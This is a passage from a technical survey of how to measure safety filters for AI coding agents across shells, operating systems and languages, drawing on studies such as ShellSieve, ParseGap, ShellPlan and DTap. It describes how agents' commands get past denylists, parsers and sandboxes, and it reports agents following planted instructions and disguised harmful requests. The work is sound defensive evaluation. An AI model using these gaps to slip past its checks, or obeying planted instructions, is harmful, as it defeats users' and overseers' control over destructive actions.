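The coverage gap is then:

gap(*o*, *e*) = C(*o*, reference) − C(*o*, *e*)

Coverage is hard to measure mainly because the denominator is hard to define. There are endless ways to write a Python script that deletes a file, so the tester can't list them all and has to decide what counts as a separate form. Suppose a filter stops one command and misses another, which gives it 50% coverage. If the tester adds eight rewordings of the first command, and the filter stops those too, coverage rises to 90% even though the filter hasn't changed. One remedy is to count each program that can do the job once, however many ways there are to call it. To compare two environments, the tester has to use the same unit in both.

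Each figure also needs a false alarm rate from the same environment, or a filter that blocked everything in PowerShell would appear to have no gap there.

### Three ways to combine environments

This example uses an invented filter that tries to stop agents from deleting a project's files. Its developers built it for Bash, where the agents do 90% of their work. The connected service in the last row could be a company's online file storage.

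| Environment | Coverage | Gap from Bash | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 95% | 0 points | 90% |
| PowerShell | 60% | 35 points | 2.5% |
| cmd | 55% | 40 points | 2.5% |
| Python | 40% | 55 points | 2.5% |
| Connected service | 30% | 65 points | 2.5% |

Weighted coverage multiplies each figure by its share of use and adds the results:

0.90 × 95% + 0.025 × (60% + 55% + 40% + 30%) = 90.1%

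This estimates how often the filter would stop a deletion in ordinary work, if agents use the tested forms about equally often. The plain mean of the five figures is 56%. It gives every environment equal weight, so it suits a developer who doesn't know where customers will run the agent, or who wants to see whether the filter was designed mainly for one environment. The worst case, 30%, applies when somebody can steer the agent into the environment where the filter's coverage is lowest.

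A manager who saw only the 90.1% figure would probably not guess that the four less-used environments together account for a tenth of the use but more than half of the misses. The figure also depends on how much each environment is used. In a company where 90% of the work happens in PowerShell and 2.5% in each of the others, the same filter has a weighted coverage of 59.5%.

Weighted coverage is also a poor target for improvement. Raising coverage in the connected service from 30% to 80% would add 1.25 percentage points to the total, while raising it in Bash from 95% to 97% would add 1.8, so a team trying to increase the total would keep refining the Bash rules.

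Even the worst-case figure overstates the filter's protection if an attacker can choose the form as well as the environment. At 95% coverage, ten independent random tries have a 40% chance of including at least one miss, and an attacker who has read the rules can do better. Since each summary is useful for a different question, it seems best to publish the figure for each environment so that readers can calculate the summary that fits their own risk.

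### Counting stops and false alarms

Whether a prompt to the user counts as a stop can decide the result. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, sent 99 dangerous cases to three AI models, which could execute the action, refuse it or ask a person. One model executed 4% of the cases, refused 5% and asked about the rest. Its coverage is 96% if every question counts as a stop, and 5% if the user approves everything. If users caught dangerous commands as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6%, coverage would be about 17%. (Jing reached the models through a third-party service and kept no proof of which models answered, so the numbers are better as an illustration of counting than as a comparison of models.)

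False alarms are also hard to measure, because whether a deletion is harmless often depends on who asked for it. A test that uses dangerous deletions and harmless file listings mostly shows whether the filter can tell deleting from listing. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the operation fixed. Each of its fifty scenarios puts one complete request, such as a particular refund, in four contexts. The user has permission in two of them, and in the other two the permission is missing, for example because somebody withdrew it. A reviewer that always blocks or always approves therefore gets half of the contexts wrong.

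On the 160 test contexts, one small reviewer model let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, so its coverage was 100%, but it also let through only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. It often failed to answer in the required format, and the software treated an unreadable answer as a block. Unreadable answers accounted for 58 of the blocked forbidden requests and most of the blocked permitted ones. The model had correctly denied only 22 forbidden requests. When Jing and colleagues forced its output into the right format, coverage stayed at 100% in that run and the model approved 71 of the permitted requests, which cut false alarms from 88% to 11%.

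The same problem could easily produce a false gap between shells. If PowerShell's quotation marks broke a reviewer's answers more often than Bash's did, the reviewer would appear to cover PowerShell better. Testers should therefore record whether the filter judged the action or blocked it only because of an error (failed closed).

Adding a second filter can also raise coverage while blocking many more permitted requests. In a separate test with 1,215 requests under formal access policies, a second reviewer corrected the first one's only wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests that the first had allowed.

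### How many forms are enough

Suppose a tester tries 20 forms of deletion in PowerShell and the filter stops them all. If the true miss rate is *m* and the forms are a random sample, the chance of seeing no miss is (1 − *m*)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 14%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A perfect score on 20 forms is thus still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a filter that misses one form in seven. With 60 forms the limit is about 5%, and with 300 it is about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of forms gives nearly the same answers.)

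The gap between two coverage rates is even less certain than the rates themselves, because both contain error. If a filter stops 19 of 20 forms in Bash and 12 of 20 in PowerShell, the measured gap is 35 points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 points to nearly 60. With 200 forms in each shell and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between about 27 and 42 points.

These calculations assume that the forms are independent, but they seldom are. Testers take forms from memory, a model's suggestions or variations on a few known tricks, and they may learn little more from twenty variations on one trick than from one. Test cases can also affect each other. Jing ran 65 test programs against one shared set of files, so blocking one program could change what a later one found. Jing therefore compared whole runs instead of treating the 65 results as independent.

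A larger sample doesn't help if all of it misses the same situations. Jing looked for such gaps with mutation testing, in which a tester deliberately damages the filter and checks whether the tests fail. The undamaged filter had decided all 61 cases in the main test table correctly. Jing then made 50 damaged versions, and the tests caught 46 of them. Three of the four they missed revealed situations that no test case covered, such as a permission that named a path through a symbolic link. Whether the tests caught the fourth depended on which files were on the disk, and they did catch it after a single decoy file was deleted.

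Teams could use the same method to check a comparison between shells. If they remove the filter's PowerShell rule for deletion and the PowerShell score stays the same, no test case depends on that rule.

### ShellSieve and the search for one miss

In June 2026, Chen and Lin published ShellSieve, the tool behind their finding that most denylists are incomplete. They say a denylist *fully blocks* an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation and, on the computer in question, every other command that performs it with any arguments. A list that blocks only some of these commands blocks the operation *incompletely*. Because at least one command must be blocked, a list isn't counted as failing to prevent file copying if the people who wrote it never tried to prevent it.

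ShellSieve covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. It goes through the computer's programs one at a time and gives each program's documentation to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which proposes arguments that might make the program perform one of these operations. ShellSieve then runs the program with those arguments in a sandbox with fresh test files and checks the effect. For reading, it puts a random marker in a file and accepts the proposal only if the marker appears in the program's output. If the check fails, the model receives the error and can revise its proposal, up to five times. The full run took three hours and cost $25.

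Executing the commands is the best feature of this design. Language models sometimes invent options that a program doesn't have, and stopping or missing a command that could not have worked shouldn't count for or against a filter.

Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the 1,709 denylists were incomplete, meaning they had at least one known miss. This is a share of lists, not a miss rate for commands, so a list that misses one form counts the same as a list that misses two hundred. For example, if each list independently stopped each of 200 forms with a probability of 99%, the lists would have an average coverage of 99%, but about 87% of them would miss at least one form and count as incomplete.

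Counting the commands missing from each list shows more about its coverage. An incomplete list needed 217 more commands on average to block reading fully. The number ranged only from 200 to 222, so the fullest of these lists were hardly closer to full coverage than the thinnest. The lists had about eight rules each, so most of them probably blocked only a small fraction of the forms of reading that ShellSieve found. Other operations required fewer additions, with averages of 98 commands for creating a file, 97 for writing, 54 for deleting, 39 for copying, 11 for changing the owner and 3 for changing permissions.

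These counts give an obscure program the same weight as one that agents use every day. Chen and Lin found that, for most of the operations, the lists were more likely to miss programs that rank low in Debian's usage statistics. Coverage weighted by use would therefore be higher than the repair counts suggest. Nobody appears to have calculated this weighted figure, which is the one that matters for honest mistakes.

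The lists also tended to miss programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations. These programs got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. List authors may leave them off on purpose because agents need them for harmless work. Among programs whose short community help page mentioned the operation, 40.1% worked as a miss, compared with 5.7% of the others. Chen and Lin had suspected the opposite, that list authors overlook abilities that a program's ordinary documentation doesn't mention. List authors could therefore find many of the missing entries by reading the help pages.

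All of these figures are lower bounds, since the model surely didn't generate every form. A denylist can do much better against the forms an agent happens to try than against a systematic search. In tests of whole agents, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that switching on a denylist cut the share of attack checks that succeeded from 41.7% to 1.3%. On different tasks, an allowlist cut it from 98.1% to 50.0%.

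ShellSieve ran its tests on a single image of Debian 13.5 Linux with the standard tools, and did not test Windows or macOS. Most of the lists would presumably do worse in PowerShell, where Claude Code ignores rules written for Bash, but ShellSieve's results can't show by how much.

### ParseGap and the checkers of eight agents

Chen and Lin assume that the gate applies its list without error. Real gates also have parsers, which can misread a command. In November 2026, Li (2026, *ParseGap*) tested the checkers, including their parsers, of eight agents: Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code.

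Li gave each command to the product's unmodified checker. Separately, Li ran the command in Bash inside an isolated Linux container and recorded which programs it started and which files it changed. Li counted a miss when the checker allowed a command whose recorded effects broke the policy. Li calculated the miss rate only over commands that broke the policy when they ran, which left 4,174 dangerous cases in six sets.

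The main policy was an allowlist that permitted about two dozen programs and Git commands for inspecting files, and prohibited lasting changes. Li compared it with a denylist, which permitted a broad range of programs and prohibited ten by name. The table gives results for one set of 968 cases that Li generated from templates. Its last column gives the allowlist's false alarm rate, which is the share of 161 harmless read-only commands that the checker did not approve by itself.

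| Agent | Dangerous cases allowed, allowlist | Dangerous cases allowed, denylist | Harmless commands not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 7.4% | 17.4% |
| Codex | 2.1% | 7.2% | 23.0% |
| Continue | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 22.3% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| Cline | 42.7% | 42.7% | 0% (in another mode) |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 87.0% | 1.9% |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 70.4% | 2.5% |

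In six of the eight agents, the checker allowed more of the dangerous cases under the denylist than under the read-only policy, often several times as many. Continue and Cline gave the same results under both policies, presumably because they rely on built-in checks. Some of the increase in the other six came from the looser policy rather than faulty checking, because Li selected cases that broke the read-only policy, and a denylist of ten programs doesn't prohibit every change to a file. But a user who thought ten deny rules made the agent safe would have faced much the same danger whether the checker failed or the policy permitted the command.

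The products' results differ partly because some are more cautious than others. Mistral Vibe, Codex and Continue allowed the fewest dangerous cases, but they also held up harmless commands most often. Gemini CLI did better than expected from this pattern, at least under the allowlist, with few misses and few false alarms.

The choice of cases mattered as much as the choice of product. In another of the six sets, Li used programs that the allowlist permits for inspecting files, but with arguments that make them write files or start other programs. Every checker allowed some of these 55 cases, from 16.4% in Continue to 85.5% in Qwen Code. Codex allowed 70.9% of them, compared with 2.1% of the template cases. Its miss rate across all six sets pooled is about 5%, because nearly two thirds of the cases come from one set of automatic variations. The plain mean of the six rates is about 26%, and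 the worst is 71%. All three figures describe one filter in one shell under one policy. A tester who used the template cases in Bash and the 55 argument cases in PowerShell would find a large gap even if the filter worked equally well in both.

The Codex results also show why coverage should be measured with all filters in place. Codex's read-only sandbox, tested alone, prevented every lasting file change in the 55 cases. But when a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran it outside the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 cases got past both filters. Li reported the defects to the developers on 22 November 2026, so later versions may behave differently.

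Li ran all the commands in Bash 5.2 on Linux. ParseGap therefore measures large differences between products and between kinds of command, but it does not test whether coverage differs between Bash and PowerShell, or between Linux and either macOS or Windows.

### The price of ShellPlan's coverage

Li also built a stricter gate, ShellPlan, which translates the command into a plan, checks the plan and then starts its programs directly, so no shell reads the command a second time. ShellPlan understands only part of Bash's grammar. For 20 common tools, it specifies which options and arguments it accepts, and it sends anything outside that specification to a person.

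Li proves that ShellPlan never passes any part of the command to a shell and that, apart from its own fixed read-only checks, it directly starts only programs from the approved plan. Li also proves a limit on which files an approved plan can change, assuming the tools behave as their specifications describe. Li tested part of this assumption on 1,213 tool options and found no mismatch between a tool and its specification over whether an option takes the next word as its value.

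ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 dangerous cases. Most of the cases are variations on shared patterns, and Li wrote both the gate and many of the tests, so this is weaker evidence than the same result on independent random draws, which would almost certainly mean a true miss rate below 0.1%. Li's own reviews found eight security flaws in an early version of ShellPlan and six in the next. The final version still had one known gap, which involved certain Git folders when the policy allowed writing.

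In a separate test, ten models worked through nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones with different gates in place. No one was there to approve commands, so any command that ShellPlan sent for approval failed, and the agent had to find another way.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
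| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2 ms |
| AI reviewer | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

Li calculates that zero successes in 90 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.1%. Agents completed 93 harmless runs without a gate, but 19 fewer with ShellPlan. Fifteen of the lost runs came from four tasks that deliberately asked for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support, which Li included to see whether agents could recover. On the six ordinary development tasks, agents completed 49 of 60 runs with ShellPlan and 53 without a gate. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed every ordinary task and 56 of their 60 harmless runs overall. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a gate, mostly because they were worse at rewriting a command after ShellPlan rejected it. A person who could approve commands would have rescued many of the lost runs,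 but would have had to answer more prompts.

ShellPlan's false alarm rate depends on the sample as much as coverage figures do. It held up 7.5% of the 161 harmless commands in Li's test set. On read-only steps from recorded sessions of real coding agents, it held up 25% in one collection and 100% in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests that tracking the current folder would fix this. Until then, ShellPlan would be almost unusable with an agent that starts every command this way, however good its coverage.

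This looks like a reasonable trade for a team that runs strong models on Bash and can tolerate some prompts. The approach would need a new translator and new specifications to work on PowerShell, and the false alarm rate there could be quite different.

### Matching forms across operating systems

A gap in coverage between Linux and Windows is meaningful only if the test cases on the two systems correspond. Jing has come closest to a matched test, with an experimental filter that was first evaluated on Windows and then moved to Linux.

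The Windows half of *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) used 313 test cases on Windows 11 with PowerShell, including 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action. Jing excluded five of these attempts because they could not run in PowerShell. A text-matching gate let through 43.6% of the remaining 117 and stopped none of the 54 harmless tasks. Jing's full design with an operating-system sandbox let through only 7.7% of the attempts, but 11.1% of the harmless tasks failed.

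The 7.7% came from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran suitable cases in the real one, 5 of 66 had an effect, or 7.6%. None of those five were among the five that the model had predicted, so the similar rates don't show that the model was accurate. The real sandbox blocked writing outside the project folder on every drive, but blocked deletion outside the folder only on the drive that held the project. In the model, a process that couldn't write to a place couldn't delete there either. Coverage of one operation is thus a poor guide to coverage of another.

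Jing reports in the later Linux study that only 216 of the 313 cases had a form on Linux that the filter could judge. The filter allowed 30 of these that were marked "deny" in the Windows answer key. Only 10 of the 30 could be blind spots in the filter, because they reflected a real difference in how the two systems protect files. The other 20 should not count as new misses. In 9 of them, a translation error had turned a path to a protected file into a path inside the project, and in 11, the translated case no longer contained the document or script that held the danger.

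Jing also re-examined 25 cases that had seemed to have no Linux counterpart, comparing them by what they accomplish instead of by command name, and found counterparts for all but four. The exceptions involved the Windows registry, where the system stores its settings, and a Windows management tool. Another case translated exactly but changed its meaning, because Windows ignores capitalization in the names of environment variables and Linux doesn't. A rule that protected a folder through such a variable on Windows could point to a different place, or to nothing, on Linux.

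The Windows results come from one machine and one version of PowerShell, and Jing calls the Linux comparison an audit because the expected answers still reflected how Windows works. Jing therefore doesn't present the two studies as a measurement of a coverage gap. Subtracting one study's miss rate from the other's would mix differences between the filters' environments with differences between the test cases. For a sounder comparison, researchers would start with an operation, write its usual forms separately for each system, and run every form without the filter to confirm that it works.

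## Testing the same agent in several environments

Testing a filter with prepared commands leaves out the agent, which chooses its own commands in real use. A harmful request to an agent can fail because a filter blocked it or because the agent made a mistake. Comparing Linux with Windows requires distinguishing these two causes, because agents don't use both systems equally well.

### Building a matched test

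A matched test starts with a description of an operation and the harm it would do, without naming a command. For example, the tester would use "Delete the only copy of a team's photographs" rather than "Run `rm -r` on the photo folder", which assumes a Unix shell. The tester puts the same photographs in an equivalent folder on each system, gives the agent's account equivalent privileges, makes the same request and lets the agent choose how to carry it out. Whether the filters should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. To compare what users get, the tester leaves each product in its default configuration, even if that means a sandbox on Linux and none on Windows. To find out whether the model itself refuses less often on Windows, the tester has to switch off any filter that exists on only one system.

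Keeping the harness constant can be difficult. For *OS-Bench*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) removed Linux or Windows support from open-source programs and had coding agents restore it, in 140 tasks. The three harnesses used for the Linux tasks could not run in Windows containers, so the Windows tasks used another harness with similar tools. The best combination of model and harness solved 26.4% of the Linux tasks and 20.4% of the Windows tasks. This six-point difference doesn't measure the effect of Windows, because the tasks and the harness also differed, and changing the harness can noticeably change a model's results even on one system.

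As with single commands, the tester first has to confirm, with the filters off, that each version of the task can be done. For *OS-Omni*, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) run a known solution to each task to confirm that the scoring program accepts it, then check that the program rejects failed attempts. They also estimate how many steps a person would need and revise tasks that are much longer on one system. In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a simple check that a run fails if the agent does nothing. In a safety test, the same check would confirm that the scoring program doesn't count an untouched machine as harmed.

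Virtual machines can behave differently from physical computers. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which runs macOS in a virtual machine, also ran every task on Apple hardware and dropped those whose results differed.

Each harmful task also needs a harmless version that requires the same skills. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) creates such pairs on Android by keeping the request the same and changing what is on the phone. In one pair, the agent is asked to share an image over Bluetooth. The image is innocuous in one version and shows credit card details in the other. An agent that shares neither image may be bad at using the phone. If it shares only the innocuous one, it has probably recognised the risk. The harmless versions also provide the false alarm rate for each system.

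The score should depend on what changed on the machine. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines a benchmark that counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. The agent also refused in between 5% and 28% of the attacks counted as successful. These should count if the photographs are gone, but not if the call failed and did no damage. A tester can find out which happened by checking the folder instead of relying on what the agent said.

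### When a less able agent looks safer

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 harmful tasks on Linux and the matched versions on Windows, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| A filter stopped the agent | 60 | 40 |
| No filter stopped it, and it completed the harm | 30 | 25 |
| No filter stopped it, but its attempt failed | 10 | 35 |

The filters stopped 60% of the tasks on Linux but only 40% on Windows, a coverage gap of 20 percentage points. Completed harm was still lower on Windows, at 25% compared with 30% on Linux, because the agent was worse at using Windows. When nothing stopped it, it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts on Linux (75%) and 25 of 60 on Windows (42%). Counting only completed harm could therefore make Windows look slightly safer.

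That protection could disappear with the next model. If a new version were as capable on Windows as on Linux and the filters stopped the same tasks as before, it would complete 75% of the 60 tasks they didn't stop, or 45. That would raise the share of harmful tasks completed on Windows from 25% to 45%.

The calculation assumes that the failed attempts got past the filters. For instance, the agent may have issued a delete command that nothing blocked but that had the wrong path. If the agent failed before trying anything dangerous, the filters had nothing to block. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), another Android benchmark, excludes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the planted danger. If every failed attempt in the example had ended that early, coverage would be 60 of 90 on Linux (67%) and 40 of 65 on Windows (62%), and the gap would shrink to about five points. The tester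 therefore has to record how far each failed attempt got.

Excluding failures can also bias the comparison, because the tasks that remain on Windows may be easier. A fairer method is to compare only the pairs in which the agent reached the dangerous step on both systems. The harmless twins provide another check. If the agent completed 85 of them on Linux and 50 on Windows, the tester would have good reason to attribute most of the extra failures on Windows to the agent's lower ability there.

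An agent's ability can differ greatly between operating systems. In the OS-Omni tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 89.6% of the Linux tasks, 66.7% of the Windows tasks and 50.0% of the macOS tasks. People completed between 74.6% and 79.8% on each system, so the Windows and macOS tasks weren't generally harder for people. Shen and colleagues used a different set of 48 tasks for each system, and the agents worked only from screenshots, so some errors may come from misreading the screen. An agent that types commands might show a smaller or larger drop.

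Command-line agents also have trouble with Windows. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a real session in which an agent, asked to deploy some code, joined two commands with `&&`, which the user's version of PowerShell rejected. A harmful command line written that way would also have failed, so a test that counted only completed harm would have recorded a safe result.

*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing attacks on web applications through three agents. The agent that let the fewest attacks through also completed only 76% of harmless tasks, and when an attack did not get through this agent, the researchers never traced the failure to a refusal. The agents differed by at most two of 44 cases, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure its size.

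Such cases are easier to see when testers record both whether an agent began an attack and whether it completed it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, tested command-line agents on 140 harmful tasks in a benchmark called AdvCLI. The model GLM-5.1, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, began 84.6% of the multi-stage attacks but completed only 23.1%. The completion rate alone would make the agent seem much more cautious than it was. The start rate, however, overstates how often it was willing to do harm, because an attack counted as begun once the agent called any tool, and that call could have been a harmless look around.

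### Testing the pairs

The tester needs to know which tasks the filters stopped on each system to judge whether the 20-point gap in the invented example could be chance. Suppose the filters stopped 36 tasks on both systems, 24 only on Linux, 4 only on Windows, and 36 on neither.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside the 72 tasks with the same result on both systems. If the system made no difference, each of the other 28 would be equally likely to fall either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4, in either direction, is:

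*p* = 2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276 + 20,475) ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.00018

The numbers in brackets are the ways in which 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 28 tasks could fall on one side. A common approximation uses only the two counts:

χ² = (24 − 4)² ÷ (24 + 4) ≈ 14.3

This gives a probability of about 0.00016. By either calculation, chance is a poor explanation.

The gap is still 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 30, though the test doesn't measure its size. Two unrelated sets of 100 tasks with the same stop rates would give a wider interval, from about 6 to 34. Pairing narrows the interval when requests that are hard to recognise as harmful on one system are also hard to recognise on the other, because the comparison then removes much of the variation between tasks.

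Agents don't always behave the same way, so a tester may want to run each task several times. Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, though, so five runs of 100 tasks still count as only 100 pairs. The tester should first reduce the runs to one result per task and system, for example by taking the majority result.

Jing used a paired comparison to measure the effect of the operating-system sandbox on Windows 11. When the sandbox was removed, 45 of 88 dangerous test cases changed from stopped to executed, and none changed the other way. The probability of this happening by chance (the p-value) is 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The comparison is convincing because each case ran twice on the same machine and only the sandbox changed. In a comparison between two operating systems, the versions of a task can also differ, as some of Jing's did after the move to Linux. A small p-value doesn't show whether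 the filters or mismatched versions of a task caused the difference.

### DTap on Linux, macOS and Windows

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, come closest to testing the safety of the same agents on several operating systems. They ran agents on a Linux file system, macOS and Windows, and scored each attack by checking the state of the environment afterwards. The table gives the attack success rates against two agents. The disguised requests present a harmful task as legitimate work. In the hidden-instruction tests, the user is innocent and an attacker has planted instructions in a file or a tool.

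| Agent | Test | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Plain harmful request | 0% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| | Disguised harmful request | 84.0% | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| | Hidden instructions | 37.5% | 26.7% | 10.6% |
| | Harmless task | 85.7% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | Plain harmful request | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| | Disguised harmful request | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.7% |
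| | Hidden instructions | 17.6% | 20.4% | 7.7% |
| | Harmless task | 78.6% | 75.2% | 83.5% |

For both agents, Windows has the worst result on plain requests and the best on hidden instructions, so no single ranking of the systems fits both. The tasks aren't matched across systems either. The Linux set covers nine categories of risk, such as unauthorised access to files, while the macOS and Windows sets share six other categories and include work in a graphical desktop.

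Every agent tested with the plain requests on Linux refused them all, while on Windows every agent completed between 9.2% and 20% of them. GPT-5.4 was somewhat less able on Windows than on Linux, so greater ability is unlikely to explain its higher completion rate there. The models may refuse less reliably on Windows, but the Windows requests may also have been less obviously harmful. A follow-up using matched versions of the same tasks on both systems could distinguish between these explanations.

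A test machine's settings can matter a lot. In the hidden-instruction tests, the attack success rate averaged 16 percentage points higher on macOS than on Windows. Chen and colleagues attribute this to administrator rights. An agent on Windows had to find and click a confirmation dialog to get them, whereas the macOS machine granted them without a password, a setup few people would want on their own Mac. The researchers chose it because every task that needed those rights would otherwise have failed.

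Their results by category fit the explanation badly, though. It predicts a large difference for tasks that need administrator rights and almost none for data theft or surveillance. Averaged over the eight agents, the attack rate on macOS was about 37 points higher for data theft and 32 for surveillance, but only 21 points higher for gaining extra privileges and slightly lower for damage to the system. Each of these categories has only eight macOS tasks, so one task changes an agent's rate by 12.5 points.

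The Windows rates are also uncertain. For GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, the main results give 13.0% for hidden instructions on Windows, but a later breakdown that should match them gives 35.0%. The same agent's rate on macOS was 38.8%, so the larger figure would remove most of the gap between the two operating systems.

### What other benchmarks cover

Most of the other safety benchmarks use only one operating system. AdvCLI uses three Linux machines in a private network. Luo and colleagues argue that Linux is representative because Windows users can run it through WSL and macOS is a related system. That argument is reasonable for attacks that depend on shared Unix tools, but it doesn't cover agents that work in PowerShell on native Windows.

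Several desktop tests build on OSWorld, an ability benchmark usually run on Ubuntu Linux. According to *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, OS-Harm adds 150 safety tasks to OSWorld, covering harmful requests, planted instructions and harmful actions nobody asked for. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) has 492 risky tasks for a similar virtual machine. A model judges whether the agent intended the risky action, and fixed rules check whether it happened. The ten models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Agents were weak at the time, so the researchers made some risks easier to trigger, and those tasks may be too easy for today's agents.

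OpenAgentSafety focuses on office work, such as handling credentials and financial records. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes a filter inside the operating system, reran 361 of the OpenAgentSafety tasks. Without the filter, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. The filter stopped 78 of those 106 (74%) before the harm was complete.

Some benchmarks already use matched tasks to study something other than the operating system. *ShellBench* (2026) compares safety on the same everyday tasks across models and harnesses. RealCLI has 101 command-line tasks, each in two versions with the same environment and outcome check. In one version the agent receives all the instructions at the start, and in the other a scripted user gives them gradually and sometimes changes them. Overall success rates barely differed between the two versions. The same design would work for comparing Linux with Windows,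 although each system would need its own scoring program.

| Benchmark | Environment | Tasks | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, Chen and colleagues | Linux, macOS, Windows and 11 other domains | 6,682, of which 3,876 are attacks | Final state | Plain harmful requests succeeded in 0% on Linux, 0–6.3% on macOS, 9.2–20% on Windows |
| AdvCLI, Luo and colleagues | Linux | 140 harmful | Start of action and verified effect, separately | Average success of 46.1% on single techniques and 18.7% on multi-stage attacks |
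| RiOSWorld, Yang and colleagues | OSWorld-style desktop | 492 risky | Intention and completion, separately | Agents intended harm more often than they completed it |
| OpenAgentSafety, as run for *ActPlane* | Office work | 361 safety | Unsafe action completed | 106 unsafe without the added filter, 28 with it |
| MobileSafetyBench, Lee and colleagues | Android | 250, of which 100 are low-risk | Actions and device state | GPT-5 had the best balance of safety and usefulness |
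| OS-Omni, Shen and colleagues | Linux, macOS, Windows, phones and web | 300 harmless | Final state | GPT-6 Astra completed 89.6% on Linux, 50.0% on macOS, 66.7% on Windows |
| OS-Bench, Jin and colleagues | Linux and Windows | 140 programming | Program tests on both systems | Best results of 26.4% for Linux and 20.4% for Windows |
| RealCLI, Liu and colleagues | Command line | 101, each in two versions | Final state and quality of collaboration | The best combination solved about half |

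None of these benchmarks combines the same harmful tasks on both Linux and Windows with a harmless version of each task and a record of which filter stopped each attempt.

### Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be subtracted

Comparing a Linux score from one benchmark with a Windows score from another can misstate the difference between the operating systems. For example, in the DTap tests, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Agents SDK completed 20.0% of the plain harmful requests on Windows and none on Linux, a difference of 20 points. On AdvCLI, also run on Linux, it completed 15% of the direct harmful requests. Subtracting that figure from the DTap Windows score would give a difference of only five points. Both Linux tests used the same model, toolkit and operating system, so the 15-point difference between them must come from the tasks, the setup, the scoring or chance.

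Ability scores vary as much. On *WindowsWorld* (April 2026), the best agents completed about 20% of professional tasks, most of which involved several Windows applications. In November, GPT-6 Astra completed 66.7% of the Windows tasks in OS-Omni. The models improved in between, but the tasks also differ, and the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

Safety benchmarks may rank the same models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94) on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests, for example, and still follow instructions planted in a web page. The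 disagreement is another reason not to treat "safety on Linux" or "safety on Windows" as a single quantity that any benchmark can measure.

The same caution applies to system cards, the documents in which AI companies publish safety results for new models. An agent safety score is useful to users of a particular operating system only if the card lists the operating system, shell, harness and active filters used in the test. A result from Linux with a sandbox would be a poor guide to Claude Code on native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox. If a company tested matched tasks on both operating systems, it could also publish how many tasks its filters stopped only on Linux and how many only on Windows, so that readers could run the paired test themselves.

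## Gaps across natural languages

The user's language matters for filters that interpret the request. These include the acting model's own refusals, the AI reviewer that judges whether the user agreed to an action, and guard models, which are separate AI models that classify requests, answers or actions as safe or unsafe, often before the main model receives the request. A sandbox works the same way whether the user writes in English or Telugu, and so does a command gate, because `rm -r` is the same command in either case.

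The concern dates from 2023, when researchers translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. According to *Lumen-bench* (2026), this raised the success rate against GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but later tests still show gaps.

### Why a filter misses the same request

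The simplest cause of these gaps is a lack of training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight guard model, describes early tests in which harmful prompts got past the guard far more often after translation. The underlying model could handle the other languages, but its safety training had included no harmful examples in them.

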